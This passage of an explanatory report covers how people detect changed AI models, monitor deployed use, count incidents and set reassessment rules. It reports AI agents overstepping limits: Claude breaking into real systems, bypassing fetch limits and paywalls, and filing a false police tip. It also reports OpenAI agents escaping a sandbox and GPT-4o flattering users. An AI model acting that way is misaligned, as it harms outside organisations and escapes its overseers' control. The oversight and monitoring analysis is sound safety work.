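where y and y′ are replies from the reference, w and w′ are replies from the service, and E is an average over pairs of replies to the same prompt. The function k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. To find out whether the difference could be luck, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups differ as much.

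In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden pattern in word choice that marks text as AI-generated.) The test was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in precision to 16 bits. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

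In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each check cost less than $1. At the 5% significance level, one or two services would be expected to fail by chance. Some differed from Meta's published model by more than an entirely different model would have. But the test detects any kind of difference, including harmless ones, so a customer still needs a quality test to tell whether a service is worse.

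With an open-weight model, the tester can run the published weights as the reference. With a closed model, the bank would have to use the developer's own service or replies it saved when it first assessed the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used developers' own services as the reference to test "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't prove that a service faithfully provides the model, since the test covers only the sampled questions. Song adds that such tests fail when a provider uses a substitute model for 20% of requests or fewer.

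Tracking output probabilities is a more sensitive method, if the provider returns them. Suppose a model's chance of answering "yes" to some question is 83%. A tester who sees only the answers would need about 5,400 of them to estimate that figure to within one percentage point, but a tester who sees the probabilities can get it from one request. The tester can then ask the same few questions every hour and look for a lasting shift. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because rounding depends on the software and on how the server groups requests. The tester therefore has to learn the normal range first.

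Auditors who have the model's weights can detect changes even more reliably. Song describes TOPLOC, in which the provider attaches a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal activations to every 32 tokens, and the auditor reruns the text to check the fingerprint. Another method, DiFR, distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Besides the weights, both methods require the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, so they suit an evaluator working inside the company better than a customer.

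### When the provider recognises the test

A provider that knew the bank's test questions could send them to the full model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did this in the cases above, but a customer comparing unfamiliar resellers should allow for it. A service that stores answers can also hide a change unintentionally, because it may return last month's reply to an identical question and so keep the bank's score steady after the model has changed.

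The bank can send its questions from an ordinary account, spread them among real requests and vary details such as the customer's name. It can also compare the model's scores on its fixed questions with those on new questions of the same kind. If the score on the fixed set stays at 90% while the score on new questions falls to 80%, the provider may be treating the fixed set differently, or the new questions may just be harder. Sending the new questions to a second provider of the same model would help show which explanation is right.

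### Proving which model produced a reply

Cryptographic proof of inference could remove the need to hide the test. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November, built with researchers from several other institutions. It works in three steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them.
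2. For each reply, the provider computes a proof that the committed model would produce it from that prompt.
3. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, without needing the weights.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports timings for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and serves roughly 16 million requests. The customer needs about 17 seconds to check a proof for a 1,024-token request.

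Two independent systems make different compromises. The cost figures use different baselines, so they show the rough scale and not a ranking.

| System | Largest cost reported | Proof size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 94 times ordinary serving, per GPU | About 19 MB | By default it checks only one token, and it doesn't check random sampling |
| Sable | 50 times computing the same tokens | About 140 MB for 4,096 tokens | Its proofs would gradually leak secret weights, so it suits open-weight models |
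| FlashProve-Next | About 103 times, on a very small model | About 8 MB | By default a provider could skip almost half the computation unnoticed |

FlashProve and Sable also prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while commercial services normally use floating-point numbers. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit model in its most likely token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable the figure is 13.7%. An honest provider would have to serve the whole-number version or accept that it couldn't prove some genuine replies. FlashProve-Next avoids this problem by checking random pieces of the original computation within a tolerance.

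No bank would pay 70 times the price to have every answer about overdrafts proved, but it could ask for proofs of a random sample. The provider would have to lock in its replies before learning which ones it must prove. If it used the wrong model for 1,000 of them, proving a random 1% of all replies would almost certainly expose it, but would add 70% to 95% to the computing bill at FlashProve's cost. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add less than 10% and catch the provider about 63% of the time. Secure hardware that attests to the software it is running is far cheaper, but customers have to trust the chip maker. Song cites a 3% to 15% loss in speed for this approach.

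According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, proving which version of a model is running seems feasible with current methods and would let an auditor determine whether it is the one that outside evaluators tested. The evaluators would have to record the commitment during their tests, and ideally check proofs then too.

If OpenAI had offered such proofs in April 2025, it would have needed a new commitment for the GPT-4o update, and customers could have seen on the first day that the weights had changed. They would still have had to test the model to find out that it had started flattering users. A commitment to the weights alone would also not have revealed OpenAI's change to the hidden instructions that Sunday night. FlashProve-Next is designed to cover those instructions too, but its largest full test so far used a model with 4 billion parameters.

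## Monitoring real use and finding harm

Somebody has to measure what happens when the summariser is in use, because patients could be coming to harm even if the vendor proves it still runs the model the clinic tested. For example, doctors may have stopped reading the full notes, or started using the summariser on hospital discharge letters, which nobody tested it on.

### Six things to monitor

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of this kind of work, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It divides monitoring into six categories, each for a different question, and the clinic could find a measure for each.

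| Category | Question | A measure for the clinic's summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Share of 100 randomly chosen summaries a month that omit an allergy |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Share of notes that fail or take longer than 30 seconds |
| Human factors | Is it clear to people, and is its output good? | Share of summaries that doctors sign without opening the full note |
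| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Number of notes containing hidden instructions, and how many of those instructions the summariser followed |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules that apply? | Share of notes that the vendor deletes by the agreed date |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Allergic reactions to prescribed drugs at all clinics with the product, compared with similar clinics without it |

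The clinic could collect the first five with its vendor's help. The last needs data from many clinics.

Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025, which brought together more than 200 people from government, companies, universities and civil society. Participants said they had no trusted standards to monitor against, often didn't know what to measure and lacked correct answers to compare outputs with. They also said that companies share little about incidents or about how people use their models. They described weak incentives to monitor and report, because customers may not pay for monitoring and a company that reports an incident may harm itself. Other complaints were the cost of computing and human review, and the difficulty of hiring qualified staff.

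Human factors came up relatively more often in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Their report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how common each difficulty is, and it covers papers only up to June 2025.

### Who can see what

A developer that hosts its own model can see the requests and replies, as far as its contracts and privacy rules allow, but it seldom sees what happens next. If the model's summary of a patient's record leaves out a penicillin allergy, the developer has no way of knowing whether the doctor prescribed penicillin.

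The clinic's vendor sees one product, and the clinic sees outcomes only for its own patients. Suppose the summariser contributes to one serious reaction per 100,000 notes. A clinic that writes 10,000 notes a year would see about one such case every ten years, and would probably blame a careless doctor. A vendor with 200 clinics of that size would have about 20 cases a year, enough to notice a pattern, but only if the clinics reported them.

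The public mostly sees complaints and news stories. An employer may not know which AI tools its staff use, because some of them use personal accounts. Nobody sees most use of open-weight models, since people can run them on their own machines.

Only the developer has some of the information. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) gives the labour behind content moderation as an example, and reports from interviews that developers often treat such disclosures as a low priority unless they affect sales or legal compliance. Rao and colleagues also cite legal obstacles, since activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and developers make privacy promises to business customers.

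Those obstacles apply mainly to the text of conversations. Each month, the 200 clinics could send their vendor the model version and counts of notes checked, allergies omitted and reactions suspected. The vendor could then pass the totals to the developer, and nobody outside a clinic would have to read a patient's note.

### Grouping conversations without reading them

Developers with millions of conversations a day can't have people read them all, and users would object if they tried. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic has its own models do most of the reading. Clio works in five steps:

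1. A model summarises each conversation in terms of a chosen feature, such as the task the user wanted done. Software records simpler features, such as the number of turns.
2. Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts summaries with similar numbers into the same cluster.
3. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and description for it.
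4. Clio arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, so that "writing assistance" might contain "help writing a dark comedy".
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can colour by features such as how often the model refused.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model omits private details first from the conversation summaries and then from the cluster descriptions. Clio discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Finally, another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information, including information that could identify a small business or village.

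Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit based on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters, though that is a small sample for a tool meant to analyze millions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio is good at finding patterns that no single conversation reveals. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless on its own, but the accounts belonged to a spam operation, and Anthropic banned them. Clio also exposed faults in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. The classifiers wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and they often missed translations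 of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A missed flag doesn't mean that Claude complied, and the classifiers were compared with another model's ratings, so these figures are better for finding weak spots than for measuring them.

For that safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Privacy therefore depends on limits on staff access, without the stronger protections used in the version that outsiders read about. Both choices are defensible, but people shouldn't treat the privacy results for that version as evidence about the one used to catch abusers.

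The published results also leave out business customers, so a clinic's notes would not appear in them. Anthropic runs safety searches on some traffic from businesses that build on its models, but not on traffic from certain organisations whose contracts prevent it from keeping their data. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish what a user intended or what happened after the conversation, and that it can't rule out a given kind of abuse. They also say it isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, partly because such a case may never form a cluster.

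Other developers have published similar overviews of use. Rao and colleagues mention *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), which also reports only totals. Researchers have begun to attack the privacy of such systems, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) targets summaries of the kind Clio produces. One weak point is the minimum cluster size. A minimum of, say, 50 conversations hides a person only if the others in the cluster belong to strangers, and an attacker could create many accounts and fill the cluster with invented conversations that resemble the victim's. This risk applies to any developer that publishes detailed clusters, and the usual remedy is to publish less detail.

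### One harmful conversation in 100,000

To find rare harm, developers run classifiers on individual conversations. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That sounds accurate. The share of its alarms that are true is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the rate of harm, s is the share of harmful conversations caught and f is the share of harmless ones flagged by mistake. With these figures it comes to about 0.9%. In ten million conversations, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, or about 110 false alarms for every true one.

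For a service with ten million conversations a day, checking every alarm at three minutes each would take about 500 hours, or more than 60 people working full days. Each reviewer would see a real case only about once every five and a half hours, and people who keep seeing false alarms tend to start dismissing them. A manager can measure how often reviewers dismiss real cases by adding known harmful ones to the queue unannounced. The review would also expose about 10,000 harmless conversations to strangers, and hiring more staff would only make that loss of privacy easier to cause.

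For half the alarms to be true, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless conversation in 100,000. A second automatic check is more practical. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and removes 99% of the false ones, reviewers get 81 true cases and about 100 false ones, roughly nine hours' work, but the system misses 19 harmful conversations instead of ten. The second model may also make some of the same mistakes as the first, so it will probably save reviewers less time than these figures suggest.

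Investigators can also look at all of a user's conversations together. At these rates, someone with ten harmless conversations has about a 1% chance of causing one false alarm, and almost no chance of causing three if the errors are independent. The errors won't always be independent, since someone who often plays Dungeons & Dragons could cause false alarms repeatedly. CyberScoop describes Anthropic using this approach against a Chinese hacking operation. Classifiers detected suspicious activity, and investigators used Claude to examine many prompts and answers together, because a single request to scan for vulnerabilities could come from an attacker or a defender.

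Finding out what the classifier misses is much harder. In the example, it missed ten harmful conversations among the almost ten million it didn't flag. Someone who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding even one. A developer can write its own harmful conversations to test the classifier, but the "90%" then measures performance on invented cases, and real abusers may write differently.

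*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the company's automated monitoring found the model getting round a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 of its outputs and being clearly dishonest in fewer than one in 500,000. These rates include only the behaviour the monitor detected, so their accuracy depends on how well it detects such behaviour.

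Anthropic has used two-stage review on a far larger scale to search its own records. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests that a faulty set-up had connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a later search of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and related work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed these and found four break-ins. People would have needed about 460,000 hours to review the flagged transcripts at three minutes each, so the search depended on an AI reviewer. But Claude could have missed kinds of misbehaviour that it doesn't recognise as serious.

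### User reports and field studies

Users notice faults that no classifier is designed to detect, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o and Claude's server faults in 2025. But complaint counts are hard to interpret. If complaints double, the product may have become worse, more people may be using it, or a news story may have prompted more users to complain.

The people who report problems are also unusual. Workshop participants told NIST that most users ignore pop-up surveys and that those who respond tend to be unhappy. Others don't know they can report a problem or find reporting too much trouble. Above all, users can report only harm they notice. A patient who never sees the summary can't complain that it left out an allergy, and a user may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's flattering answer that led them to a bad decision. Reports are often impossible to investigate without the conversation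 attached, but attaching it may disclose someone else's private information.

In a field study, researchers observe people using a system in their ordinary work and measure the results. At the clinic, they could record how often doctors open the full note and compare prescribing errors with and without the summariser. Field studies are the most direct way to connect a model's output to an outcome, and they can reveal habits that do not appear in conversation text.

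Field studies are slow, and they need many visits when the harm is rare. Suppose doctors without the summariser prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to in one visit in 1,000, and using it doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 23,500 visits in each group. Doctors may also take more care while researchers are watching. One workshop participant said that an organisation could take months to approve even a study exempt from full ethics review. By then the vendor might have changed the model behind the service. Researchers also need patients' records to measure outcomes, so the clinic would have to obtain consent or have another legal basis for sharing them. Patients who refuse consent may differ from those who agree.

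Field studies are therefore better suited to studying common problems, such as doctors who stop checking, than to counting injuries. The clinic could learn a lot by recording for a few weeks which documents its doctors open, without anyone reading the notes.

### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect reports of harm across many products, so they can show that a failure at one company has already happened at another. They depend heavily on news coverage and voluntary reports, and Rao and colleagues note that each database uses its own criteria. The term "AI incident" has no settled definition. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may never be reported, because no single case is serious enough.

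OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in one such database, is public and explains why the database counts the event as an incident. But an AI system wrote the summary, and the entry is dated 1 September, although the break-ins it covers took place between April and July. The entry refers to three organisations. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January. Readers who rely on a database should check each entry against the latest statement from the people involved.

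Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that documented incidents are increasing, and Particle.news' *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Finds Adoption Surging* (2026) gives the index's total for 2025 as 362. This total can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because nobody knows how much AI was used or what share of incidents was recorded. If use doubled while the number of reports rose by half, the rate of reported incidents would fall by a quarter. Privacy may also prevent a hospital from publishing the details that would let others recognise the same fault.

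### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates this to 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the tip.

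Two days later the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It groups the behaviour into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the model's tool for fetching web pages

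Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. The company says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. The evidence supports this for the police tip, which the website marked as spam and never forwarded.

A developer that waits for outsiders to report its agents' mistakes may never hear about them. The spam filter prevented harm, but it also meant that nobody complained, because no detective followed a false lead. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations affected by the earlier break-ins had detected them before Anthropic made contact.

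Anthropic was in a good position to find the false tip early. The model was doing the company's own work, so there was no customer privacy to protect, and a submitted form is a distinct event that software can log. An automatic alert whenever an agent submits a form to a government website would have produced far fewer false alarms than a general search for "bad behaviour". Developers still need to search old transcripts for failures that nobody anticipated, but these searches can miss things too. Anthropic's first search for the break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while assembling transcripts requested by METR, an outside evaluator, and that led them to the January break-in.

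*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since switched off live web access in its internal evaluations. That protects outsiders from the tests, but customers still send agents to real websites, often with instructions as vague as those in the tests. Anthropic accepts that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures and that ambiguous tasks come up every day in ordinary use. A customer's agent could just as easily submit a false form, and the developer might have no right to look at the transcript.

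### What 13 providers tell the public

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assesses how much the public learns from this monitoring. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that several large technology companies founded. Two of its researchers, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, drew on over 150 sources, including papers and websites. They cover 13 providers, which Smith (2026) lists in *Report on foundation model impacts released*: Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Pratt and Tanjaya divided four practices into 19 activities and rated the progress of the leading providers and of the rest.

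| Practice | Leading providers | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about use | Significant | Limited or moderate (the published summary gives both) |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The public knows more than ever about what people use foundation models for and how the models might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, for example, but not the prevalence of other kinds of misuse. They voluntarily disclose some security incidents but often overlook broader harm to users and society, and they collect feedback on security more readily than on other safety problems. Providers of open models find the reporting guidance hard to put into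 practice, even when they want to follow it.

These ratings measure what providers publish. A provider could monitor its service well and publish little, or publish a lot about use while missing most of the harm. The findings agree closely with NIST's, but the two reports aren't entirely independent, because Pratt reviewed a draft of the NIST report and both reports draw on some of the same research.

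The emphasis on use over harm fits what developers can easily measure, since tools like Clio count topics much better than injuries. It also fits their interests, because a chart of popular tasks is good publicity, while an estimate of how often a model contributes to a suicide or a fraud could end up in a lawsuit. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 describes how attackers misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 and tries to estimate how much the model helped them. But a collection of cases can't give a rate of misuse. For that, a developer would have to publish how many conversations it screened, how many it flagged, how many flags reviewers confirmed, and how well the classifier did on known harmful cases, which it could do without revealing any conversations.

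## Deciding when an assessment has lapsed and who must act

Suppose the clinic's monthly check of 100 summaries finds three that omit an allergy. In March, a test supported the claim that at least 99% of summaries include every allergy, and the clinic has relied on that finding since. A summariser that only just met that standard would omit allergies from three or more summaries in about 8% of months, so the result could be bad luck or a sign that something has changed. If nobody has agreed beforehand what to do, the vendor will probably call it bad luck, and doctors will go on relying on a finding that may no longer be true.

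### Writing an expiry into a finding

A validity condition is a stated fact on which a finding depends, such as the model version, and whose failure cancels the finding. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every certification list its conditions and define a "material" change, meaning one that requires a new evaluation. After such a change, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it. For the clinic, the March finding could read:

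> In March 2026, the summariser included every allergy in all 300 notes tested. This supports a rate of at least 99% for English-language outpatient notes from this clinic. The finding lapses if the model version, the vendor's instructions or the software that shortens notes changes, or if a monthly check of 100 summaries finds more than two omissions. Otherwise, it expires on 30 September 2026.

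A condition is useful only if someone can check it. The clinic can count omissions itself, but it needs the vendor to confirm that the version is the same, or must use the tests for detecting a changed model. The limit of two omissions would cause about one false alarm a year if the summariser only just met the standard.

The expiry date is there because some changes go unnoticed. If a finding has five conditions, and each has a 1% chance a month of failing without anyone realising, the chance that all five still hold after t months is

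0.99^(5t)

The chance that the finding still holds would be 86% after three months, 74% after six and 55% after a year. These figures are illustrative because nobody knows the real odds, but a finding that depends on many hard-to-check conditions should expire sooner.

A finding that a model has a dangerous fault should remain in force longer than a finding that it has none. If testers get a model to write working malicious software, the warning should stand until a new test shows that the fault is gone. Otherwise a developer could remove the warning by releasing an update.

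### What should trigger a new assessment

Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year. Releases, training runs and incidents would trigger separate reviews, and software would continuously monitor the behaviour of the live service. They acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in a model should trigger recertification. They also warn auditors against overreacting. This is sensible because vendors would have a reason to hide small corrections if each one meant repeating every test.

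For a single product, a workable rule is to treat a change as material if it could plausibly push the result past the claim's threshold, and to run a short test when in doubt. The company's expectations are not enough to decide this. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, but the updated model flattered users and endorsed their delusions.

This table applies the rule to the three products. Each entry names the findings that the trigger cancels.

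| Trigger | Bank's chat service | Coding agent | Clinic's summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Accuracy on fees; refusal of harmful requests | Rate of deletions outside the project folder; quality of code | None until the vendor fine-tunes and installs it, then the allergy and refusal results |
| New tool | Access to customers' accounts cancels findings on privacy | The ability to send email cancels any finding that the agent doesn't leak passwords | Access to old hospital records cancels the allergy result |
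| New use | None, but no finding covers mortgage advice | None, but no finding covers work on live servers | None, but no finding covers discharge letters |
| Incident | A run of wrong fees cancels the accuracy result | Two deletions in the first 1,000 customer tasks cancel the deletion rate | Three omissions in a monthly check cancel the allergy result |
| Worn-out test | If the provider stores answers to the bank's questions, every score since it began | If the agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the deletion rate | If the vendor trained on the test notes, the allergy result |

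A single incident doesn't always disprove a claim about a rate. If the coding agent's true deletion rate were exactly the claimed limit of one in 10,000 tasks, the chance of at least one deletion in the first 1,000 tasks would be about 10%, but the chance of two or more would be only about 0.5%. The company should investigate the first deletion immediately and withdraw the claim after the second.

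Some findings remain valid after most triggers. For example, a new model version doesn't affect whether the bank's customers can reach staff, though job cuts might. Saturation alone doesn't invalidate any finding in the table, because none of them ranks products against each other.

### A schedule for the three products

The products also need routine checks, because many changes don't announce themselves.

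| When | Bank's chat service | Coding agent | Clinic's summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the time | 100 questions a day | An alert for every deletion outside the project folder | 100 summaries a month |
| Before each new version goes live | Questions on fees, bad ideas that invite flattery, and harmful requests | 30,000 automatic tasks | 300 notes that mention an allergy |
| Findings expire after | Six months | Three months | Six months |
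| Once a year | Whether customers can reach staff | Who approves risky commands | Whether doctors open the full note |

Findings about the agent lapse soonest because its customers keep connecting it to new tools and giving it new kinds of work. If a clinician needs ten minutes to check each summary, checking the summaries of the clinic's 300 notes takes 50 hours. A small vendor can manage that for one or two new versions a year but not for one every week, so it has good reason to bundle its changes.

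Each trigger needs a named person who can act on it. The vendor should tell the clinic before it changes the model, and someone at the clinic should have the authority to suspend use of the summariser until it passes the new test. During a suspension, doctors would read the full notes, as they did before. The bank should ask its provider for advance notice and the option of staying on the old version for a few weeks. If the provider refuses, the bank has to rely on its daily questions to detect a change after customers have encountered it.

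A company also has to show that it has fixed any fault an assessor finds. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company send a record of what it did and why to the assessor and to a body that oversees assessors. The assessor would then retest the product where people use it and check that the fix hadn't caused related problems. The company and the oversight body would get the full report. A business that uses the model would be told how the model performs in that business's setting, but not the developer's trade secrets. The clinic's vendor would therefore get test results that the EU's documentation rules don't entitle it to.

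### What companies do with outsiders' findings

In November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which looks for public evidence that companies act on what outside evaluators find. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them. They then narrowed these down:

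1. They kept 211 adverse findings, each based on evidence about an identifiable model or developer and describing a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
2. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
3. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A general statement about taking safety seriously would not count, nor would a fix that the company made without crediting the evaluators.

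The 86% may therefore include findings that companies acted on. A company might fix a fault quietly because describing it would help attackers, or it might tell only the evaluators. It might also replace the model before announcing a fix. The share of findings that led to no action could be far below 86%, but the public record can't show how far. Researchers could narrow the range by asking the evaluators behind a random sample of the 154 findings whether the fault was still there when they last checked.

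The result is still troubling, because someone who relies on a model can't use a fix that they don't know about. If an evaluator reports that hidden instructions can mislead the bank's model, and the developer says nothing, the bank has to assume that the fault remains. The researchers also found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that only one of those cases involved binding action.

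### What the rules require

Four sets of rules cover reassessment, incidents and outside evaluators for the most capable models.

| Rules | When to reassess | Incidents | Outside evaluators | Status and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | When the case for a model's safety no longer holds, and generally every six months for a company's most capable models | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Code requires them for models with systemic risk, with exceptions | In force; the AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
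| California's SB 53 | Yearly review of the company's safety framework; new report for a new or substantially modified model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Companies must disclose how far they used them | In force since 1 January 2026; the state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Within 72 hours | No duty to hire an auditor | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; the state Attorney General enforces it |
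| White House accord | A board committee should aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027 | None among the published deadlines | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |

The EU's rules come closest to setting validity conditions. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way of meeting the Act's duties. A signatory must update its report on a model when something seriously undermines the case for the model's safety. Further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model or a serious incident could all do that. The Code's exceptions are generous, though. A company can skip outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

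In California, the company itself decides what counts as a substantial modification. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a company with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how it makes that decision and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures. But a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so some voluntary promises become legal duties for as long as they remain in it. The company can remove a promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

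Outsiders can't easily judge how SB 53 is being enforced. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this, and the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

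None of this would help the clinic much. The state laws mainly cover catastrophes, and the Code's safety chapter covers risks of a similar scale. An unannounced update that made a summariser omit more allergies would usually fall outside both, so the clinic has to write its conditions into its contract with the vendor.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's servers, yet California didn't require a report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require actual harm:

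- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind doesn't require harm, but an incident must meet all three of its elements. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine each element in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

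First, the model must have used deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The agents did get round OpenAI's restrictions, but they may just have been using every available means to finish the task. Second, the deception must have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills but hadn't designed the test to make them attack a real company, so the breach arguably meets this element. Third, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because the damage was limited and fell far short of mass injury.

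KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* offers a simpler explanation, which is that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's text better, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to produce the behaviour in question. The state reached the same practical result. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

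Under the definition, a company has to report an incident only once it knows whether the model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown. Often only an investigation could establish that, and the government is supposed to use the report to decide whether to start one. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date, a short description, and the reasons the incident qualified. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws have the same gap. The EU's Code has a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which comes closer to covering what happened.

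OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily. It has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the Trump administration announced an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on them at a meeting, as Stan (2026) describes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

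| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor; set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
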